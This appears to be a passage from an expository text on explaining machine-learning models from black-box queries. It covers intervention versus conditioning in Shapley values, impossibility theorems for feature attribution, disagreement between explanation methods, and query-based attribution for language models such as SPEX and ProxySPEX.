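Choosing the sampling distribution takes more judgement than the rest, and the right choice depends on the type of input. To explain a model that answered questions about a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues generated new questions with a simple language model that chose each word based on the previous one. For the zebra picture, they used pieces of other images instead of the usual grey patches because they thought this made the explanations more robust. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen the grey patches and would have got a different anchor from the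 same network.

### One hiring model, four explanations

Even for a single model, much depends on these choices. The moving company's model again selects exactly the applicants who can lift heavy weights. This time there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift heavy weights, so the model selects half of all applicants. Its inputs are gender and lifting ability, and the analyst wants to explain why it selected a particular man.

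With QII, she replaces his gender with that of a random applicant, and the decision never changes. When she replaces his lifting ability the same way, the decision changes half the time. So gender has an influence of 0 and lifting ability an influence of 0.5.

MFI, by contrast, can give men and women different scores even though the model ignores gender. Among real applicants, the average output is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, compared with 0.5 overall, because gender is correlated with lifting ability. If the analyst instead generated applicants whose gender and lifting ability were unrelated, both scores would be 0.5. Vidovic and colleagues leave this choice open, since their definition works with any random input.

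For anchor-LIME, the result depends on how she draws the samples for the rule "man". If she overwrites gender in random rows of the dataset, as the 2016 method does, half of the rows come from women and keep those women's lifting ability. The model hires half of the samples, so the rule has a precision of 0.5, the same as a rule with no conditions. If she samples real men instead, the precision is 0.8. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.95, while the rule "can lift" has a precision of 1 with either sampling method. But if 96% of men could lift, "man" would reach the threshold when she samples real men, and the method could return a rule about a feature that the model never uses.

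A linear surrogate like ALIME's can reproduce this model exactly, with a weight of 1 on lifting ability and 0 on gender. Without regularisation, least squares finds these weights from any sample that includes both strong women and weak men. ALIME's ridge regression penalises large weights, which can shift some weight to a correlated feature. Lifting ability and gender have a correlation of 0.6 among these applicants. With a penalty equal to a tenth of each feature's variance, lifting ability gets a weight of 0.87 and gender gets 0.07.

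| Method | Lifting ability | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| QII, for the hired man | 0.5 | 0 |
| MFI with real applicants | 1 for "can lift" | 0.8 for "man", 0.2 for "woman" |
| Anchor rule, overwriting the feature | Precision 1 | Precision 0.5 for "man" |
| Anchor rule, sampling real people | Precision 1 | Precision 0.8 for "man" |
| Linear surrogate, no regularisation | 1 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct. The disagreement about gender comes from how the analyst treats lifting ability when she fixes or changes gender. She can leave lifting ability unchanged, which is intervention, or let it shift with gender as it does among real applicants, which is conditioning.

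The methods can also disagree when intervention and conditioning give the same averages, because they summarize the model's behavior differently. One example is a model that outputs the product of two independent features, each 1 or −1. MFI gives 0 for either feature alone, while QII gives each a Shapley value of 0.25 when influence is measured as the probability that the output changes.

### The case for intervention

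The debate over the two kinds of sampling has mostly been about SHAP, but it applies equally to the other methods. Papers often call intervention "marginal" or "off-manifold" and conditioning "observational" or "on-manifold".

Janzing and colleagues defend intervention with an example in which two binary features are always equal, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. The moving company would fit this example if every man and no woman could lift. For a hired man, conditioning gives gender a credit of 0.5 if the analyst learns his gender before his lifting ability, and 0 if the order is reversed. The average is 0.25, which is half of the total credit, whereas intervention gives gender 0.

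Janzing and colleagues explain that giving credit to an unused feature does not contradict the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game, not the model. In the game that conditioning defines, gender adds something because it reveals the applicant's lifting ability.

Their main argument is causal and separates the facts about a person from the entries that the model receives. Gender and strength may be connected in complicated ways in the world, but the entries cause the model's output, and an analyst can study that effect without knowing anything else about causes. The analyst intervenes by setting one entry and leaving the others as they were. They credit QII with containing all these ideas, at least implicitly, in 2016.

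For this reason, Janzing and colleagues think that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by conditioning, but that the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software, which amounts to intervention, is right. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers who were trying to improve on this approximation.

They also ran experiments with linear models, including 1,000 runs on motion data from smartphones, and intervention had smaller errors than conditioning. This is weak support because they took the right answer for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is exactly the Shapley value under intervention. Anyone who favours conditioning would reject that standard.

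Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditioning fundamentally flawed. For two features, he shows that its result is the average of two causal stories, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. The data supports neither, so conditioning in effect treats correlation as causation. In a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with standardised features and correlation ρ, the first feature receives

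φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is 0, but the feature still receives ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld's objection is strong if the reader takes an explanation to be about causes, but weaker if she only wants to know what a feature reveals about the likely decision.

### The case for conditioning

Intervention can produce descriptions of people who do not exist, such as Rozenfeld's example of a driving-licence holder under 16. He regards this as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and expects that researchers can at least partly fix it. Frye and colleagues consider it the clearest reason to avoid intervention, because the model was not trained on such inputs and its outputs for them may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* gives the example of a classifier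 that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If an analyst hides pixels by blackening them, the explanation for a real picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

Frye and colleagues studied the problem on artificial data where they knew the right explanation. They created 10,000 records of 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features were centred on the wrong number, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest values. Intervention failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditioning made far fewer errors.

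Replacing some features of a record with values from another often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1. The model flags most such mixtures as outliers, so the explanation reflects oddities that the analyst introduced. The test favoured conditioning, though, because the 20 features were nearly copies of one another, and because Frye and colleagues had designed the data and so could condition exactly.

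Their other argument is about which models count as the same. In the example of the company where every man and no woman can lift, the company's model makes the same decision about every real applicant as a model that hires exactly the men. The two models differ only on strong women and weak men, who do not exist in this example.

| Explanation for a hired man | Lifting ability | Gender |
|---|---|---|
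| Intervention, model that uses lifting ability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Intervention, model that uses gender | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditioning, either model | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Frye and colleagues think that two models that behave identically on the data should have the same explanation. If explanations are computed by intervention, a company could switch from the second model to the first and report that gender no longer matters, although it would hire the same people as before. Janzing and colleagues would reply that an explanation should show that the models differ, because the difference would affect hiring as soon as a strong woman applied.

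Frye and colleagues also showed this with real data. They trained a neural network on the census income data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The second network's Shapley value for sex was zero when computed by intervention, while the Shapley values computed by conditioning were similar for both networks. The zero doesn't show how the network treats women, just as it didn't for the classifiers that Datta and colleagues trained without gender.

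Conditioning is also harder to calculate, because a dataset may contain few or no people who share certain values with the applicant. Frye and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate either how the other features are distributed among such people or the averages directly. The explanation depends on that model as well, much as ALIME's depends on its autoencoder.

### Loans and genes

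*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither intervention nor conditioning is right in general. It recommends intervention for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditioning for those that are "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, co-wrote the paper. It was partly a reply to Kumar and colleagues, who had criticised Shapley values for having two versions.

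Their example of the first is a loan. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they computed the Shapley values by intervention. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value under intervention equals the change made by replacing the feature with its average. The example still illustrates a real difference, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

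*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this way of choosing. It argues that being "true to the model" separates a model from the population an organisation uses it on, which doesn't help in judging its effect on real people. This is a fair criticism of an audit that only checks whether the model uses gender. QII can partly address it by taking the gap between groups as its quantity of interest.

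For the second kind of explanation, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those, and trained a Lasso model to predict it. Ranking the genes by conditioning recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by intervention. Lasso tends to select only one gene from a correlated group, and it can be the wrong one. Conditioning spreads the credit across the group, so a biologist is more likely to test the gene that matters.

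Combining intervention with Elastic Net, a form of regression that keeps correlated features together, gave about the same benefit. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the calculations for conditioning took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to train a different model than to change the explanation method.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The index still had importance under conditioning, because it correlates with waist size and other features the model used, but it had none under intervention. They suggest conditioning could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, though a simple check of correlations might do as well.

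### A third option, and recent advice

Changing a model's inputs is easily confused with changing the world. QII's value of 0 for gender means that changing the entry in the gender column would not change the decision. A rejected woman might still have been accepted had she been a man, because she might then have been stronger. Sarpong and Commey call this confusion a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses, and note that claims about changes in the world need assumptions about how the data came about.

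*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds causal assumptions into the calculation. When the analyst sets a feature, the features it causes change too, but features merely correlated with it do not. In the original hiring example, where 80% of men and 20% of women can lift, gender gets 0.15 of the credit for hiring a man if she assumes that gender affects strength, and 0 if she assumes that a third factor accounts for the connection. This version is the most informative if she knows the causes, but she cannot tell from the data alone which assumption is right.

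Recent guidance mostly agrees that the analyst has to decide on a question before choosing a method. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) covers methods that describe a whole model or dataset. MCML's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a summary from the research centre where several of the guide's authors work, states that no single score can reveal more than one type of association. A feature may help predict an outcome on its own but add nothing once the other features are known. Gender is such a feature in the hiring example, so a scientist asking what predicts hiring would need two scores.

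*MCIR* (2026) likewise attributes the different results to different targets, not to a failure of Shapley values. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), however, warns that the choice can produce misleading explanations and that theoretical criteria for making it have appeared only recently. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used packages rely on intervention.

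Conditioning may not fix every problem that correlated features cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, conditioning cannot reliably rank two correlated features either. If two features are almost interchangeable, equally good models may rely on either one, so their order in the explanation can change from one model to the next.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) gives the most specific recent advice. It recommends using intervention by default and reporting the results of both intervention and conditioning when features are strongly correlated. It compared the two on several datasets, approximating conditioning by drawing values from similar records. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data but 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices,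 where latitude and longitude are closely linked. On artificial data with a known answer, intervention identified the correct pair of features more accurately.

Reporting both values would work well for the moving company. For the hired man, gender has a value of 0 under intervention and 0.15 under conditioning, so a reader can tell that the model ignores the gender column but that men are still more likely to be hired.

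## How far the explanations can be trusted, from small classifiers to language models

A rejected applicant whose report gives income a score of −0.2 will probably conclude that a higher income would have helped her. The score may not support that conclusion, even if the analyst calculated it correctly. Researchers have examined such conclusions with mathematical proofs and experiments on human readers.

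### What a score reveals about changing a feature

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each feature a score. They asked whether the score shows how the output responds when that feature changes a little. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

- *Completeness* (the efficiency property under another name): the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a comparison set, called the *baseline*.
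- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. QII's Shapley values for one person's score also have them, since they equal SHAP's. LIME, both methods called ALIME, and MFI lack completeness, so the theorems do not apply to them.

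The difficulty appears even in a model with a single feature. By completeness, the feature's score must equal the output for this applicant minus the average output. In this invented example, the applicant earns $40,000, while half the people in the baseline earn $20,000 and the other half earn $80,000.

| Model | Output at $20,000 | At $38,000 | At $40,000 | At $42,000 | At $80,000 | Score for income |
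|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Income has the same score in models A, B and C, but a small raise increases the output of A, lowers that of B and leaves that of C unchanged. A small raise has the same effect on A and D, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score is based on comparing the applicant with people on very different incomes, so it does not show which way the output moves near her own income. MFI, which the theorems do not cover, has the same weakness. Its score is 0.5 for all four models, the output at $40,000.

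Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such examples exist for any number of features, under two assumptions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model behaves that way and receives that score.

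The main theorem states what this means for a user who looks at the score and chooses between two possibilities, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". *Specificity* is her probability of being right when the first is true, and *sensitivity* is her probability of being right when the second is true. Both refer to the model that is least favourable to her. Whatever rule she uses to read the score,

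specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, already reaches this limit, so no way of interpreting the score is guaranteed to do better.

The least favourable model may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For curves of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. This holds for any baseline in which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1.

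They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two gradient methods did much better than guessing on some of the tables but failed on others. On images, no method did much better than guessing, but that test treated single pixels as features, which is harder than scoring the larger patches that LIME normally uses.

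Some researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that these results call into question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

### Asking the model directly

Their remedy is for the analyst to decide exactly what to find out and then query the model about it. For example, to find out whether a small raise would help the applicant, the analyst can enter the higher income.

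If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, she can also calculate how many queries she needs. Suppose she wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more. If she tries n random increases, her probability of detecting such a change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and she never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%.

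The formula requires a value for L, which nobody can establish from black-box access alone. A decision tree has no finite L, because its output changes in jumps. But a single query about a specific change requires no assumption about L.

The theorems also apply only to a user who sees the explanation of one input. If she could compare it with the explanation for someone earning $42,000, she would see an income score of 0.3 from model A and 0.1 from model B, and could tell the two apart. She could also tell them apart by querying the model at both incomes.

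*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the group as a whole, much as the analyst could have treated the two education columns in Mr Y's QII report as one feature. It also states that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but they do propose querying the model directly.

### When methods disagree

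An analyst unsure which method to trust may run several and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

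Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four compare the top k features in two explanations, and the last two compare any features the user chooses.

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that appear in both explanations.
- *Rank agreement* counts only those that also have the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only those that also have the same sign.
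- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.
- *Rank correlation* compares two whole rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).
- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network that predicted a risk score from seven facts about a criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same position in both explanations.

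On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no correlation when they scored individual pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.001. On tables and text, disagreement between methods tended to increase with the number of features, and it may also increase with the complexity of the model.

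As with the moving company's hiring model, two explanations can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model computes 2·income + savings, with both features standardised, and an applicant has an income of −0.1 (just below average) and savings of 3 (far above average). A linear surrogate like LIME's gives the coefficients, 2 for income and 1 for savings. SHAP gives −0.2 for income and 3 for savings, because it multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average. The two methods rank the features differently and give income opposite signs, yet both describe the model exactly. The measures of disagreement therefore do not show how much of it comes from errors and how much from methods that measure different things.

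Few practitioners seem to settle disagreements by asking which question they want answered. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction. The participants thought 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose, they picked Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying, because someone who keeps only the explanations she expects will not discover that a model is behaving strangely.

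Fourteen of the participants had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve it, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much explanations of a model disagree. This may make reports less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because methods that send a model similar unrealistic inputs can produce the same error. Krishna and colleagues and Galinkin both point out that a developer can also build a model so that explanations based on perturbations are misleading.

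### Can people predict the model?

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should also help them predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part twice, and the study had 39 tests and 2,166 responses in total. Each test paired one of five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors, with a neural network that either classified film reviews or predicted income from the *adult* census data.

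The students took two kinds of test. In the first, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the second kind, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

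This design avoided several weaknesses of earlier studies. Students saw explanations for different inputs from the ones they were tested on, so the explanations did not give away the answers. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, whereas the study by the inventors of Anchors had let participants skip cases, which favours a method whose rules cover few inputs.

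Without explanations, the students were right 70.7% of the time on the income data and 62.7% of the time on the film reviews. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, with 95% margins of error.

| Method | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (±8.8) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |

LIME's improvement on the income data was the only statistically significant result among the ten combinations of method and dataset (p = 0.014). With ten comparisons, there is about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong even if no explanation helps. The study also does not show that LIME is better than Anchors, because the two differ by 6 points on the income data, with a margin of error of about 12.

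One film review shows how a correct rule can be unhelpful. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help with the new, negative prediction. After the students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were right.

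The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A company that asks customers whether an explanation helped may therefore learn little about whether they understood the model.

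Later studies have not settled how much these explanations help:

- *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the first kind of test with a trained program in place of people. With 16 training examples, the program predicted the model correctly 94.2% of the time from LIME's explanations and 89.2% of the time from anchors. This matches the order that Hase and Bansal found, but a program may use numbers that a person would ignore.
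- *MaNtLE* (2023) tested people on the *adult* data with a similar procedure. LIME improved their predictions in 15% of cases and made them worse in 38%. Anchors improved them in 19% and made them worse in 31%. The study was promoting its own method, which writes explanations in ordinary sentences and did better.
- *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared LIME with SHAP. Fifteen of 22 participants predicted a sample's label correctly with SHAP, and 15 of 24 did so with LIME.

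LIME helped in one study and did more harm than good in another, although both used the same census data. The studies differed in their participants and in how they presented the explanations, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

In an experiment Galinkin describes, participants edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients did not help them, but the coefficients of a single linear model, trained to imitate BERT on all the reviews, helped significantly. For people who want to change a model's output, a rough description of its overall behaviour may be more useful than a detailed explanation of a single prediction.

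### What changes with language models

Outsiders can often use a modern language model only by sending it a text, called a prompt, and reading its reply. This is black-box access, so the same general approach applies, but the analyst has to adapt it.

The features are now pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents, and she has to choose their size. She removes them the same way LIME and Anchors remove words.

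The output is text, so she also has to turn it into a number before she can average anything. A common choice is the probability that the model assigns to its original reply after she removes parts of the prompt. If the reply is just as likely without a paragraph, that paragraph probably mattered little. When an interface does not return probabilities, she has to measure how similar the new reply is to the original instead.

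Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Running a prompt once with a sentence and once without it therefore cannot show whether the sentence made a difference. The analyst has to repeat both prompts and compare how often each answer appears. An average over many random prompts, however, needs no extra queries. If each result is between 0 and 1, the 738 queries from the bank example are still enough, because Hoeffding's inequality covers randomness in the replies as well as in the prompts.

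The number of combinations is the largest obstacle. A prompt of 100 words has about 10^30 subsets. Even counting only groups of up to five words, there are about 79 million.

MExGen, a method from 2024, can reduce this number by scoring paragraphs first, then sentences or words. Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs, each with ten sentences of 20 words. An analyst who divides only the most important paragraph, and then only its most important sentence, scores 40 pieces instead of 2,000 words. But she may overlook an important word in a paragraph that seemed unimportant. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) states that MExGen also does not explicitly calculate interactions between pieces.

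A user could instead ask the model why it gave an answer. Kang and colleagues object that its explanation would be another output with the same limitations as the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this with a before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's, using both people and language models as judges.

### SPEX: finding the words that act together

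SPEX looks for groups of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each is negative without the other.

Suppose a model scores this sentence 0.9. It scores it 0.3 if only "fails" is missing, 0.2 if only "never" is missing and 0.8 if both are missing. (These scores are invented.) SPEX writes the score as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of words T:

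f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T).

Here S is the set of words the analyst keeps, and |S∩T| is the number of words in both S and T. Each coefficient is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. Rewriting a function this way is a form of *Fourier transform*.

| Set of words T | Coefficient F(T) |
|---|---|
| No words (the average score) | 0.55 |
| "never" | −0.05 |
| "fails" | 0 |
| "never" and "fails" | 0.30 |

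For the full sentence, the sum is 0.55 + 0.05 − 0 + 0.30 = 0.90, as it should be. Nearly all the variation in the score comes from the pair, so the best linear surrogate, which has no coefficient for the pair, would have an R² of only 0.03.

With 100 words there are about 10^30 coefficients, but Kang and colleagues observed that only a few are far from zero, and that these usually belong to sets of fewer than five words. SPEX uses this to find them without trying every set:

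1. Choose which words to remove according to a pattern that combines all the coefficients into 256 totals. Since few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain just one large one.
2. Shift the pattern by switching certain words between kept and removed, and query the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the shift affects an odd number of words in its set.
3. Work out the words in each set from the shifts that changed the sign. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from noisy transmissions, so small coefficients in the same total do not prevent this.
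4. Use the coefficients found so far to correct the other totals, and repeat step 3 until the results settle.

SPEX uses three such patterns and needs roughly 3 · 256 · 5 · log n queries, where n is the number of features and 5 is approximately the size of the largest set it can identify. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 queries for 100 features. For 1,000 features, the formula gives only 1.5 times as many.

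Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small classifier of film reviews and on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, an openly available language model. They removed random sets of words or sentences and measured how well the explanation predicted the output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better on R² than methods that score features one at a time. For one question that came with 128 sentences, SPEX identified the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer as the most important group of three.

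This R² mostly measures behaviour on texts with many words missing. If each word has an even chance of removal, a 300-word review nearly always loses between 125 and 175 words. A surrogate could predict the scores of such fragments well and still mispredict the effect of deleting one word from the complete review. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from the complete input and removing the features that each method identified as most important. On long inputs, removing the features identified by SPEX changed the output more than removing those identified by the methods that score features separately.

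Kang and colleagues also explained an error by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that outsiders can only query. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely. This is plausible, and an analyst could test it by replacing the trolley and lever with a different vehicle and control.

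### ProxySPEX: ten times fewer queries

Twenty thousand queries for one explanation is too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduced the number by using a pattern in the coefficients. If a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets made by leaving out one of its words usually do too. This was true of more than 80% of such sets in their examples from film reviews and image captions.

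Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning functions with this structure, because a tree can split on one word and then split again on a second word within a branch. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Remove random sets of words and query the language model each time.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the language model's outputs from the words that remain.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients, which requires no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 are enough.
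4. If it improves the predictions, adjust these coefficients by fitting them to the original outputs.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the queries. On four datasets, its R² was 15% to 25% higher than Lasso's, which cannot represent interactions. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more queries after Lasso had stopped.

Each explanation still takes many queries. Butler and colleagues used between 2·n·log₂n and 8·n·log₂n, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review. The largest language models they tested had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a few hundred coefficients would be enough for the much larger models that companies now offer.

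Both methods need a number for every query, and in these experiments that number came from the model's internal scores or probabilities. An outsider who receives only text would have to use a cruder number, so the reported R² values may not hold.

### Querying the model or examining its internals

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Butler and colleagues regard query-only methods as a first step towards it. These methods identify which combinations of inputs matter, and researchers can then investigate how the network uses them.

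Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to show this. An analyst with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient for all features at once. With only black-box access, she can estimate it by changing each feature slightly, which takes one query per feature plus one for the original input. Neither method helps much with a prompt, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

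Queries are also bad at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a language model changes its answer only if the prompt contains one particular sequence of three words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such sequences, so an analyst who tried them at random would almost certainly miss the right one. In principle, the network's weights contain this information, but finding it among billions of numbers is also hard.

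But access to the internals does not make an explanation reliable. Integrated gradients requires that access, yet in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues it was usually about as good as guessing. Krishna and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.001 between two methods with full access to the network.

The best argument for querying is that anyone with the same access can check the result, as with the email-header words that LIME found. A claim about an internal part of the network is harder to verify, and outsiders can't verify it at all if the company keeps the network secret. Querying also tests the product people use, including any filters or hidden instructions the company has added around the network.

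The two approaches can share an algorithm. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the *attention heads* of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the parts that move information between positions in a text. They treated each head as a feature and switched off sets of heads instead of removing words. When the aim was to keep the model's performance on a set of exam questions, they could remove more heads with ProxySPEX than with Lasso. They also found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in the deeper layers. Switching off the heads required access to the network, but the algorithm used only the resulting outputs, so it identified which heads mattered but not what each one computes.
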